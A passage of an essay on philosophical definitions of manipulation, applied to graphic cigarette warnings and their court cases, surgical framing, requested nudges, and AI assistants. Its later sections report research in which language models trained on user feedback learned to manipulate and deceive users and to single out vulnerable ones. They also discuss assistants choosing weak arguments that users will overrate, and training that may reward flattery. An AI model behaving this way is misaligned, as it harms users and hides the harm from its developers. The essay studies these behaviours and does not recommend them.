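Smokers who got pictures felt worse about smoking, read the warnings more often and remembered more of them. The pictures had no statistically significant effect on perceived risk, diseases named, intentions to quit or how much people smoked. Evans and colleagues nevertheless conclude that graphic labels are better at encouraging smokers to consider quitting. They base this on a statistical model of indirect effects, in which pictures made smokers feel worse and those who felt worse were more inclined to quit.

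In the same model, the total indirect effect of pictures on intentions to quit was 0.155. About half of that (0.079) came from bad feelings directly affecting intentions, and about a third (0.050) came from bad feelings raising perceived risk. A further 0.018 came from finding the warnings more believable, and only 0.009, or about 6%, came from reading them more closely. So the pictures prompted some thought about the warnings, but in this model most of their influence on intentions didn't depend on it.

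These percentages are rough. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not people's feelings, so people who already wanted to quit may have both felt worse and read more. The researchers did test a model in which reading came before feeling, and it fitted the data less well. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of size and position, because the text-only warning was on the side of the pack. Large words on the front might also have led people to read more.

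Unexpectedly, smokers found the labels with longer text less believable than those with the same pictures and fewer words. Giving them more of a reason did not make them more receptive, at least with this wording.

Evans, Peters and colleagues (2017) found in *Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels Are Not Created Equal* that graphic cigarette warnings can raise or lower smokers' intentions to quit compared with text alone. A brain study, *Emotional Reaction Facilitates the Brain and Behavioral Impact of Graphic Cigarette Warning* (2015), suggests that the emotional reaction contributes to the labels' effect on public health, but describes its results as preliminary.

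The 2015 trial is hard to classify under the bypassing-reason account. If manipulation means engaging too little deliberation, the pictures were less manipulative than the small text, because smokers read the warnings more when there was a picture. If it means making deliberation worse, the verdict depends on whether inferring danger from disgust is a mistake. Evans and colleagues regard feelings as a source of information about risk, as when unease warns someone off a dark alley. A critic could call the same inference a bias, and the data are compatible with both descriptions.

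We can learn even less from the trial about the norm-deviation account. Participants rated their chances of a life-threatening illness from "almost zero" to "almost certain", and nobody compared the answers with their actual chances. Even if the pictures had clearly raised these ratings, we would not know whether smokers were judging their risk more accurately.

### Whether a frightening picture can be factual

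American judges have had to consider whether a frightening picture can be purely factual. A 2009 law requires colour pictures of the health consequences of smoking on cigarette packets, and tobacco companies argue that this violates their right to free speech. The pictures' factual status matters because, under a 1985 Supreme Court decision called *Zauderer*, courts are lenient when the government makes businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

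Two appeals courts gave different answers in 2012. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law without ruling on any particular set of pictures. It gave a picture of a smoker's lungs next to a nonsmoker's as one example of a factual warning. In a passage a later judge quotes, the court said facts can "provoke an emotional response, spark controversy, and even overwhelm reason" without becoming opinions.

The other case, the D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), concerned the nine pictures that the FDA had chosen in 2011. The majority held that they were not purely factual, because the FDA meant them mainly to evoke emotion or to shock people into remembering the text. It said that the pictures of a crying woman and a man in an "I QUIT" T-shirt gave no information about health, and that the picture of a man smoking through a hole in his throat might make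 people think that this was a common result of smoking. The majority called the pictures "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion (and perhaps embarrassment) and browbeat consumers into quitting". It refused to apply the lenient standard and struck down the rule for lack of evidence that the warnings would reduce smoking.

The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven new warnings and realistic pictures by a medical illustrator. It also changed its stated purpose from reducing smoking to improving public understanding of the risks. The Fifth Circuit ruled that these warnings were factual in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024). Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the court, agreed with the Sixth Circuit that an emotional response does not affect whether a statement is true. He added that the new pictures would pass even under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because the FDA meant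 people to take them literally and any emotional effect was incidental. The companies disagreed, and R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) called the old and new warnings "materially identical".

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is close to the view that emotion lies outside reason, since the court treated a picture's aim of causing a feeling as evidence that it wasn't meant to inform. *Visual Gut Punch*, a law article about such disclosures, argues instead that they don't bypass reason just because they appeal to emotion. The Fifth Circuit didn't need to settle this, because a picture can be factual in that court's sense and still work almost entirely through fear.

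A factual picture can also be manipulative on the norm-deviation account. The companies complained that the 2020 warnings exaggerated the risks and dwelt on less common diseases. Smith answered that consequences with scientific support are factual "even if exaggerated or non-modal" (not the usual outcome). This may be a sensible reading of the law, but under Noggle's test for salience, a true warning is manipulative if it exaggerates how much a rare disease matters. Rotating the warnings could have this effect, because the 2009 law requires each one to appear about equally often, whether it concerns heart disease or something that affects far fewer smokers.

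On November 25, 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the free-speech challenge, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The warnings have still not appeared. On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit left in place an order postponing the rule, for a reason unrelated to emotion. Judge Don Willett (2026) wrote in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* that Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA probably had no authority to require eleven. A court in Georgia had already struck the rule down because the FDA failed to disclose important data while drafting it, and that decision is under appeal. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) expects American packets to remain without graphic warnings for the foreseeable future.

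### Ninety per cent survive, ten per cent die

A message can be accurate and hardly emotional, yet still influence people through its wording. Suppose one surgeon tells patients that 90% of people survive an operation, and another tells patients that 10% die from the same operation. The two statements are equivalent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

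None of the definitions separates Adler from Baum by their words alone. On the trickery account, the verdict depends on why each surgeon chose those words. If Adler thinks the patient is too frightened of surgery and mentions survival to calm that fear, this isn't manipulation. It would be if Adler thought the patient was already too hopeful but wanted the fee. Baum could have equally good or bad reasons for mentioning deaths, like the doctor in Gorin's example who wanted an elderly patient to refuse treatment.

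Some invented numbers illustrate a problem for the norm-deviation account. Suppose that 60 out of 100 patients would agree to an operation after talking to Adler, but only 45 of the same patients would agree after talking to Baum. Then at least 15 patients would decide differently depending on which surgeon they saw. If there is a right decision for each of these patients, one of the surgeons leads that patient to the wrong one, but the numbers don't show which. If the operation is right for all 15, Baum's wording misleads them, and if it is wrong for all of them, Adler's does. If the decision is a toss-up, neither choice is a mistake.

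It is also unclear whether to compare each patient with one who heard the other wording, both figures, or no figure at all. Suppose a patient who heard no figure would have imagined that half of all patients die. By that comparison, both surgeons bring their patients much closer to the truth, and neither manipulates them. If we instead compare each patient with one who heard both figures, one of the surgeons may well have moved a patient away from the right view.

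The covert-influence account is stricter about the surgeons than about the lung picture. Patients can easily work out that 90% survival means 10% mortality, but are much less likely to notice that the wording affected their choice. If Adler picks the survival rate for its effect, this looks like covert influence that exploits a weakness, however kind the motive. The same is true of Baum. A surgeon who mentions survival only out of habit doesn't intend the influence, so isn't manipulating the patient.

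On the bypassing-reason account, the verdict again depends on which version we use. A surgeon's wording doesn't prevent deliberation or obviously reduce it, since a patient may think about the operation for days. But "90% survive" and "10% die" report the same medical fact, so the difference in wording is not in itself a reason for or against surgery. If it changes the decision, that suggests the patient deliberated worse with at least one of the wordings. Levy's argument about defaults offers a possible reply. Patients might take the wording as a hint about what the surgeon recommends, and following such a hint can be reasonable. This would justify the effect only if the surgeon really did recommend the operation and patients gave the hint no more weight than it deserved.

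The covert-influence account therefore draws the clearest distinction between the surgeons' wording and the lung picture. The picture may affect people's feelings much more strongly, but they can see it and know roughly what it is for. Under the trickery and norm-deviation accounts, whether either kind of message is manipulative depends on whether it improves or worsens someone's state of mind.

Surgeons could avoid much of the problem by giving both figures, but the encyclopedia notes that they would still have to say one first. A surgeon who chose the order for its effect would be influencing patients in a way that few would notice.

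## Nudges a person asked for and persuasion toward a person's own goals

A surgeon who begins with the survival rate influences patients who never asked to be influenced. Some people do ask, by telling a friend to hide their cigarettes or installing an app that repeatedly reminds them to stretch. Others never asked, but the influence helps them do something they already wanted to do. "She agreed to it" and "it was what she wanted" both sound like defences against a charge of manipulation, but the first defends the means and the second defends the ends. A volunteer at a hypnotist's show agrees to the means without wanting to cluck like a hen. A smoker whose wife frightens him into quitting with an invented test result never agreed to be lied to, though he may have wanted to quit for years.

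### The clock set ahead by request

Suppose Eva asks her partner, Finn, to set the bedroom clock 5 to 20 minutes ahead and not to tell her how much. Finn chooses 15. One morning the clock shows 7:15, so it is really 7:00, and Eva has to be up by 7:05.

If she is half asleep, she may believe the clock, think she is ten minutes late and jump out of bed. Finn has then given her a false belief. If she is awake enough to remember the scheme, she knows only that it is between 6:55 and 7:10. She might already be late, so she gets up. In this case the clock has made her less sure of the time but hasn't given her a false belief, and getting up is a sensible response to the uncertainty.

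On the trickery account, Finn manipulates Eva if he counts on her being half asleep, because he is then trying to make her believe something he thinks is false. The account makes no exception for people who asked for the scheme. A defender of Finn could rightly say that while Eva remembers the scheme, the clock no longer tells her the time, any more than an actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage is warning the audience. But when she is half asleep, the scheme works because she has forgotten it.

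The norm-deviation account gives a mixed result. Eva's belief about the time is further from the truth than it would have been with an accurate clock. Her sense of urgency may be closer to the appropriate level if she would otherwise have dozed until 7:30. On a literal reading of the account, the false belief is enough for manipulation. A more lenient version would weigh the worse belief against the better emotion, but would need a common scale for the two.

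Finn's influence is not covert in any of the usual senses. Eva knows that the clock affects her, how it does so and what Finn is trying to achieve, and he hides only a number from her. She may not be thinking about the scheme at 7:00, but she would remember it if she were awake enough to think for a moment.

Eva deliberated in the evening, when she asked Finn for help, and the scheme is meant to spare her from deliberating in the morning, when she does it badly. Under the bypassing-reason account, Finn may manipulate her in the morning if manipulation is influence that produces a choice without deliberation. He probably doesn't under Sunstein's later wording, which defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, because he is carrying out a choice she made reflectively.

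Eva's request therefore clears Finn of manipulation on some definitions but not on others. It may matter more to whether he does anything wrong than to whether he manipulates her. A defender of the trickery account can say that he manipulates Eva but does nothing wrong, like a footballer who feints during a match.

### Consent before, awareness during, approval after

Eva agreed to the scheme in advance, but she may not be aware of it when she decides to get up, and she may not approve of it afterwards. Prior agreement, awareness at the time and later approval can each occur without the others. An employee who reads the letter about the 6% pension default and stays enrolled is aware of the default at the time, but never agreed to it beforehand. A guest of honour whose friends lure him to a surprise party with a false story can only approve afterwards.

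Consent in advance has limits. If Finn sets the clock 45 minutes fast to have the bathroom to himself, Eva's request doesn't cover what he did. The limits may also be unclear. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. They use the example to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

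Whether the assistant manipulates Alice also depends on how it refuses. If it reminds her of her own instruction and declines to place the order, it isn't tricking her or hiding anything. If it lies to her by saying that the restaurant has closed, it goes beyond her instruction, which only asked it to refuse.

It is also unclear whether Alice can withdraw her consent. Her request was a commitment device, an arrangement people make in advance so that it is harder to give in later. It does little to protect her if she can cancel it at any moment, but if she can never cancel it, she is stuck with it even after her health improves. A waiting period of a day or two might be a reasonable compromise, since cravings usually pass sooner than a real change of mind.

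People can discount an influence if they are aware of it when they choose. *Self++* (2026), a set of design principles for AI in extended reality, tries to guarantee that awareness. It would require a system to mark every nudge as its own and link it to the user's stated goals. Users could opt out or adjust the strength of the nudges, and the system would need their consent for high-stakes ones. Eva's clock could meet part of this standard if it were labeled as fast, but it would be useless if the label gave the number of minutes.

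Some people want this kind of control even over help with their own goals. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI reminders about a meeting's goals, eight of twelve participants wanted some control over the system, such as entering the goals themselves and correcting its errors. One participant didn't mind the AI asking questions but wanted to know why it was asking.

### Why approval afterwards can be weak evidence

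Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. He now approves of what the system did, but his approval is a product of the influence it is supposed to justify.

Approval is evidence that an influence was good only if people are more likely to approve of good influence than bad. Suppose a coaching app helps half of its users and misleads the other half. If 90% of the users it helps approve of it, but only 30% of those it misleads do, then a user's approval raises the odds that the app helped that user from 1:1 to 3:1. If the app also convinces the misled users that it helped them, so that 90% of them approve too, its overall approval rate rises from 60% to 90%, but a user's approval now leaves the odds at 1:1.

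In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) show how this could happen in training. They rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer who looked only at the feedback would see satisfied users in both groups.

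Eva's approval at breakfast is better evidence, because the clock changed the time she got up but not her opinion of it. By breakfast she can also check her phone and work out whether the scheme is making her punctual or just tired.

### Arranging one's own nudges

Eva could also try to manage without Finn. In *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2022) argue that people can often turn nudges into "self-nudges" by designing the surroundings in which they make decisions. A man who eats too many biscuits might keep fruit on the kitchen counter and the biscuits in the garage. Reijula and Hertwig see self-nudging as a way to reduce failures of self-control while avoiding concerns about paternalism and manipulation.

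This seems right for the biscuits. The man chose the goal and the method, knows how the method works, and can move the biscuits back whenever he likes. He isn't giving himself a false belief or hiding anything from himself, so there is little to object to under any of the four definitions. The strictest version of the bypassing-reason account might apply if he later takes an apple without thinking, but he did think when he put the apples there.

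The clock is harder to turn into a self-nudge because Eva can't keep the number of minutes secret from herself, and anyone who keeps it for her could use the secret for their own purposes. Self-nudging therefore avoids the worry about manipulation most easily when the nudge still works on someone who understands it.

Reijula and Hertwig include offices and families among the places where people could use behavioural insights in this way. But a nudge in a shared home or office also affects the other people there. When the man moves the biscuits to the garage, he nudges both himself and his children, who haven't agreed to it. For them it is an ordinary nudge. A parent may well be entitled to use it, but not on the grounds that the children asked for it.

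He could also throw the biscuits away. This is a commitment device rather than a nudge, because it removes an option. It doesn't mislead or distract him later in the evening, so it looks more like limiting what he can do than manipulating himself.

### Influence from people who share one's outlook

Most influence comes without an explicit request, but people may give certain friends or institutions a sort of standing permission to influence them. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, call this "preauthorization". They suggest that we stop checking every influence from sources we have come to trust, and that this doesn't make us feel we have lost control of our decisions.

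To see whether people judge influence toward a person's own goals more leniently, researchers asked American participants to imagine themselves in one of several versions of a story. In the voting story, a man persuades them not to re-elect the mayor. He is either a close friend who shares their worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview they don't know, and he either gives reasons or gives none. In the eating story, a local health centre recommends an app that strongly influences what they eat. The app either texts them reasons to eat healthily or flashes subliminal images of healthy food. In some versions they use the centre regularly and are confident that its mission matches their interests, and in others they have never used it.

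Each participant then rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was, from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 403 people for the voting story and 428 for the eating story. Another 382 people read a new version of the voting story, which varied the man's worldview separately from how well they knew him. The table shows roughly how much each feature changed the average ratings.

| Feature of the story | Objectionable | Manipulative | Welcome |
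|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source (voting) | −14 | −15 | +16 |
| Trusted source (eating) | −22 | −18 | +28 |
| Shared worldview (new voting story) | −15 | −13 | +18 |
| Familiar person (new voting story) | −8 | −5 | +6 |
| Gives reasons (voting) | −30 | −18 | +26 |
| Gives reasons (eating) | −14 | −22 | +8 |

A shared worldview made the same influence seem less manipulative. Merely knowing the person had a smaller effect that fell just short of statistical significance. Giving reasons also made the influence seem less manipulative in both stories, as we would expect from the bypassing-reason account.

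The ratings for the app suggest that people can find an influence manipulative without minding it very much. Participants rated subliminal images from the trusted centre about 20 points more welcome than reasons from the unfamiliar one and slightly less objectionable, but no less manipulative. Niker and colleagues treat the three ratings as measures of one thing, "undueness", because they correlate strongly, but the ratings diverge in this comparison.

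The study is less informative about consent. Nobody in the stories asked to be influenced, and sharing someone's worldview isn't the same as agreeing to be influenced by them. In the eating story, participants who trusted the health centre read that they were "health nuts", so they presumably wanted to eat healthily anyway. Their more lenient ratings could reflect the goal as much as the source.

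A shared worldview is also easy to fake. Jones, the candidate who quotes the Bible without believing in it, wins votes by seeming to share his listeners' outlook. If voters are less wary of people like themselves, that helps explain why his tactic works, but it doesn't make the tactic less manipulative.

### A weak argument for a welcome goal

In the exercise case, the user wants to exercise but has not given the AI assistant permission to influence her. Suppose she worries about money, and the assistant truthfully tells her that people who exercise earn more on average. The assistant rates this as a weak reason to exercise, because people with higher incomes may have more time and money for the gym. But it correctly predicts that the argument will persuade her.

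On the trickery account, this is manipulation because the assistant is trying to make the user give a fact more weight than it thinks the fact deserves. Mills's phrase "bad reasons, disguised as good" fits the tactic. A defender of the assistant could reply that the user's desire to exercise has been weaker than she thinks it should be, and that the argument brings it into line with her judgment. As with Eva's clock, the influence makes one state of mind worse and another better.

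On the norm-deviation account, the assistant's rating of the argument doesn't matter. If exercise raises people's earnings a good deal, the argument is better than the assistant thinks, and a user who takes it seriously isn't making a mistake. She probably is making one if exercise and earnings are linked mostly because income and leisure tend to go together.

The covert-influence account is harder to apply. The user can see the argument and knows that the assistant is trying to get her to exercise. She doesn't know that it chose this argument because she worries about money, or that it rates the argument as weak. If how the assistant selects arguments counts as part of its influence on her, then an important part of that influence is hidden.

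The user also deliberates, so the assistant doesn't bypass her reason in the strictest sense. But it may lead her to reason less well. Its choice of argument also doesn't track reasons in Gorin's sense, because it would have used any argument it expected to work better. Dowding's proposed conditions for persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, also rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept.

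The assistant could easily avoid most of these objections by adding that people who exercise may earn more for other reasons. The user would then know the argument's main weakness when deciding whether she finds it persuasive. If she lost interest, that would mean the argument had been persuading her because she overrated it.

### Influence against a person's will or interest

These verdicts don't depend on whether the user wants to exercise, but under some definitions this matters. The encyclopedia quotes a test that the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980, under which an influence is manipulative if it is both deceptive and "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it". Since the user wants to exercise, the assistant's influence doesn't seem manipulative by this test, and apparently still wouldn't be if the assistant had made up the figures about earnings.

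But Goodin's second question is ambiguous, because its wording concerns whether the *interference* is contrary to the person's will, not whether the result is. The user wants to exercise, but she might object strongly to an assistant that searches for her worries and picks arguments to suit them. If so, the interference is contrary to her will even though it serves her goal. On this reading, answering the question about ends also requires knowing which means she would accept.

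Barnhill's clause refers to a person's interest instead of their will, so it can give a different answer. Exercise is probably good for the user, but giving too much weight to weak arguments is typically bad for people, which is enough to satisfy Barnhill's clause. The two tests can also give different results for someone who wants what is bad for him. A casino that uses misleading near misses to keep a gambler at a machine he already wants to play is acting against his interest but not against his will.

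There is a good reason to leave such conditions out of a definition. The encyclopedia notes that showing that a nudge benefits its targets doesn't settle arguments about paternalistic nudges. It probably would if a benefit were enough to stop an influence from being manipulative.

### Manipulating someone into keeping a resolution

In a more serious example from the encyclopedia, Tonya has made an autonomous decision to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, which seems to support her autonomy more than undermine it. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible both that Irving doesn't act wrongly on balance and that it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

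Goodin's test has trouble explaining the second judgment, that Irving should have looked for another way. If Tonya's will is her decision to leave, Irving isn't acting against it, so under the test he isn't manipulating her. Part of the explanation could be that lying is objectionable in itself. If Irving falsely tells Tonya that her former partner has already found someone else, we can regret the lie without calling it manipulation. But this doesn't explain the judgment if he
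 relies on guilt instead, by dwelling on how much trouble her sister took to get her out.

People who think that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy also have to explain the case. They could reply, as the encyclopedia suggests, that Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy for a short time but protects it overall. This is more plausible than insisting that he does nothing even slightly wrong, and it explains both why he may be right to act and why another method would have been better. It also means that a good end can justify manipulation, though the act is still manipulation.

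The case would be closer to Eva's clock if Tonya had told Irving on the day she left, "Don't let me go back, whatever I say." He would then have her permission to try to stop her, though it would still be unclear whether "whatever I say" allows him to lie.

A claim to know what somebody really wants is also easy to abuse. Tonya's former partner might say that deep down she wants to come home, and that he is only helping her see it. Irving can point to a decision Tonya made herself. The partner would need the same kind of evidence, rather than his own certainty.

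### Stated, reflective and revealed goals

Anyone who defends an influence by appealing to the target's goals has to say which goals count. Nadia, for example, told her AI assistant in January that she wanted to run a marathon in the autumn. She has a bad knee and a new baby, and if she thought it over she would prefer to take a daily walk and get more sleep. Most evenings she does neither and plays chess with the assistant until midnight.

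At eight one evening, the assistant could serve Nadia's stated goal by persuading her to go for a run. It could serve her reflective goal, the one she would have after careful thought, by suggesting a walk and an early night. Or it could serve the goal her behaviour seems to reveal by offering her a game of chess. In each case, its developer could truthfully say that it was helping her get what she wants.

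All three kinds of goal have problems. The goal Nadia stated in January may be out of date, and her behaviour may reflect a mistake or a habit she would like to break. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour might conclude that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. Nobody can observe her reflective goal directly. Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's ideal of an observer who is "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind", and doubt that anybody can reach that state.

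The assistant may also have helped create the behaviour it now treats as evidence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives become part of the user's preferences through long interaction. If the assistant spent the spring making its chess games harder to stop playing, how Nadia spends her evenings reflects the assistant's design as much as it reflects her.

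An assistant should still respond to some changes in what a person wants, because people learn things and reconsider. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shift over time, distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The paper argues that we need to understand why the preferences changed to tell the two apart. The assistant has a better reason to stop bringing up the marathon if Nadia lost interest after talking to a doctor than if the assistant talked her out of it to get another game.

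### When the influence changes what people want

Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI system should aim for if its actions can change what its user wants. The usual mathematical model of such a system has a single reward function, which scores everything the system might do. Their model gives the user several "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. The system's actions can move the user from one state to another, so the same person may score the same action high at one time and low at another.

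They count an action as influence if it makes the user's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This is broader than manipulation under any of the four definitions, and it includes good teaching.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. A nudge makes her energised, and if the trainer then does nothing, she becomes tired again. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but when she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. When she is energised, she also wants the trainer to nudge her at times when she is tired and won't like it.

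Suppose the trainer has three chances to act, and Diana starts out tired. The total scores depend on whose view we use:

| Whose view counts | Nudge all three times | Do nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana's view at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Nudge |
| The view she ends up with | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Nudge |
| The view she started with | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Do nothing |

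In the second row, the trainer wins Diana's approval by changing her into someone who approves. In the third, the trainer respects the wishes of a tired person who may spend the whole evening on her phone. The recommendation in the first row, which seems like a compromise, depends on how far ahead the trainer looks. With only two chances to act, nudging would score −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so by that standard the trainer should leave her alone.

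Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four of the other five also recommend doing nothing. One uses the wishes Diana would have had without the trainer, another forbids the trainer to change how her wishes develop, and a third looks only one step ahead. The fourth allows an action only if every version of Diana finds the result at least as good as if the trainer had done nothing, which rules out nudging because tired Diana would object to any nudge. The last objective lets the designer choose one version of Diana as the authority. It recommends nudging if the designer picks the energised Diana and doing nothing if they pick the tired one.

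These objectives resemble ones companies already use to train AI systems. Carroll and colleagues compare the first row of the table to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. They compare the second to the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. They suggest that this training may reward flattery or hiding information. Influence on this scale has also been observed in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed.

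Bob's example has the same numbers as Diana's. He scores conspiracy theories at −100 before the system influences him and at 100 afterwards. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the system to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that no objective based only on the structure of the problem can give both answers, because the two problems have the same structure.

A definition of manipulation can use facts that these numbers don't include. On the norm-deviation account, it matters that the conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, while a reminder to work out need not mislead Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could include such facts, but doubt that designers could list everything that matters. Even if the reminder doesn't mislead Diana, that wouldn't settle what the trainer should do, since she might have a good reason to stay on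 the couch.

It isn't always safe to rely on what people wanted at the start, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. If the assistant used honest arguments to serve this sincerely held goal, none of the four definitions would have to count that as manipulation, even though Derek would no longer hold the goal once he had achieved it.

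The model also can't directly represent consent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explicitly express people's preferences about how an AI system changes their preferences. Eva's request to Finn expressed such a preference. Suppose Diana was well rested on Sunday and asked her trainer to get her off the couch during the week. If the trainer's calculation starts on Monday evening, when she is tired, and uses only her view at that time, it will leave out her Sunday request.

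## Attempts to merge or replace the definitions

Finn manipulates Eva under some definitions but not others, even though nobody disputes what he did to the clock. Some philosophers have tried to settle such disagreements by combining definitions or by looking only at the influencer's attitude. Others doubt that manipulation has a definition, or that anyone needs one.

### Pressure, and definitions joined by "or"

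One reason to combine definitions is that none of the four deals easily with pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation because the doctor neither persuades the patient nor coerces him.

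Other writers separate manipulation from coercion by the amount of pressure. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them, while manipulation involves weaker pressure.

If all manipulation were pressure, probably none of the four test cases would count as manipulation. The health agency, Finn and the AI assistant don't penalize refusal, and the employer only asks staff who want to opt out to fill in a form. But most lies wouldn't count either. According to the encyclopedia, most of these writers claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people, so they need another account for the other ways.

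Joel Rudinow offered a combined account in 1978. Rudinow first defined manipulation as trying to influence people's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness, but then argued that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness that is supposed to leave the target unable to resist. A landlord who charges a fee for late rent, for example, puts pressure on tenants but needn't be playing on any weakness. The final definition therefore includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

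This definition counts the exercise case as manipulation, because the assistant plays on the user's worry about money. It also counts Finn as a manipulator if he relies on Eva being too sleepy to remember the scheme. The employer in the pension case plays on a supposed weakness if it counts on inertia, but not if it expects staff to read the letter and take its advice. The lung picture is harder to classify, because it is unclear from Rudinow's wording whether a smoker's fear of disease is a weakness or good sense.

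Gorin has also proposed a definition with alternatives, which Cohen quotes and criticises. Someone must deliberately influence another person to do something, without coercion, and one of these conditions must hold:

- The influencer believes that the person lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- The influencer believes that the person has sufficient reason, but acts from some other motive.
- The person's sufficient reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless gets the person to act for a different reason.
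- The influencer uses means that do not reliably track reasons.

Gorin counts powerful defaults among the means that don't track reasons, so this definition settles the pension case if 6% is a powerful default. Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either.

Cohen's other objection is that we need some grasp of manipulation before we can apply the alternative definitions correctly. In one example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful contacts there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. In a second example, David knows that Dina is interested in him, seeks her out, and gives her the same advice with the same hope. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina only in the second example, but nothing in Gorin's definition indicates that it matters who started the conversation.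 A defender of Gorin could reply that David manipulates Dina both times, but too mildly the first time to bother anyone.

None of these either-or definitions explains what its alternatives have in common. They may have nothing in common, in which case we use the word "manipulation" for two different things. Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, would accept that conclusion only reluctantly, and suggests that the common factor is the idea of a mistake.

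Patricia Greenspan's definition requires elements of both coercion and deception, rather than either one, at least as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads her 2003 paper. Manipulation is partly each but not fully either. A teenager fits this definition if he presses a friend to smoke and exaggerates how much everyone will despise the friend for refusing. But the peer pressure would still look manipulative without the exaggeration, and so would a trick that involved no pressure. If manipulation required both elements, none of the four test cases would count, because none combines deception with anything like coercion.

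### An "or" definition for language agents

AI researchers have also combined the philosophers' accounts. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, consider AI systems that can act only by producing text. They call such a system's communication manipulative if it meets these conditions:

1. The human registers something from the language agent.
2. The human responds in a way that benefits the agent.
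3. The response results from at least one of three causes:
   - something has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
   - the human has adopted a faulty mental state;
   - the agent puts pressure on the human by making it costly not to comply.

The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. Its benefit condition partly replaces the intention requirement in other definitions by separating manipulation that the agent's objective encourages from mere error. A response benefits the agent if, for example, it earns the agent a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues think developers can often check for a benefit because they know what objective they trained the system on.

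Suppose two companies build exercise assistants, and both assistants give a user the same weak argument about earnings. Each user overrates the argument and goes to the gym. The first company trained its assistant with a reward for every workout a user logs, so the assistant benefits from the user's response and, under the definition, the argument was manipulative. The second company rewarded only factual accuracy, so its assistant gains nothing from the workout and the same argument was not manipulative. Applying the definition to this case therefore requires knowing how the company trained the assistant.

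Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It covers pictures of the dangers of smoking, which don't necessarily harm the people who see them. It also covers stories that play on the emotions, jokes that rely on a brief false belief, and plot twists, though they suggest that some of these might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They accept this breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, including behaviour that may benefit the person. That makes sense for a developer looking for things to investigate, but a developer deciding which replies to block would also need to know which of them are harmless.

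The other test cases don't involve a language agent. If one had sent the pension letter, we would still have to decide how little deliberation counts as bypassing it and whose standard makes a mental state faulty, because the definition borrows both phrases without settling these questions. Pressure is also a problem, because having to fill in an opt-out form might count as a cost. If an agent had set the clock, Eva's request would make no difference, because the definition has no exception for consent.

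### Careless influence

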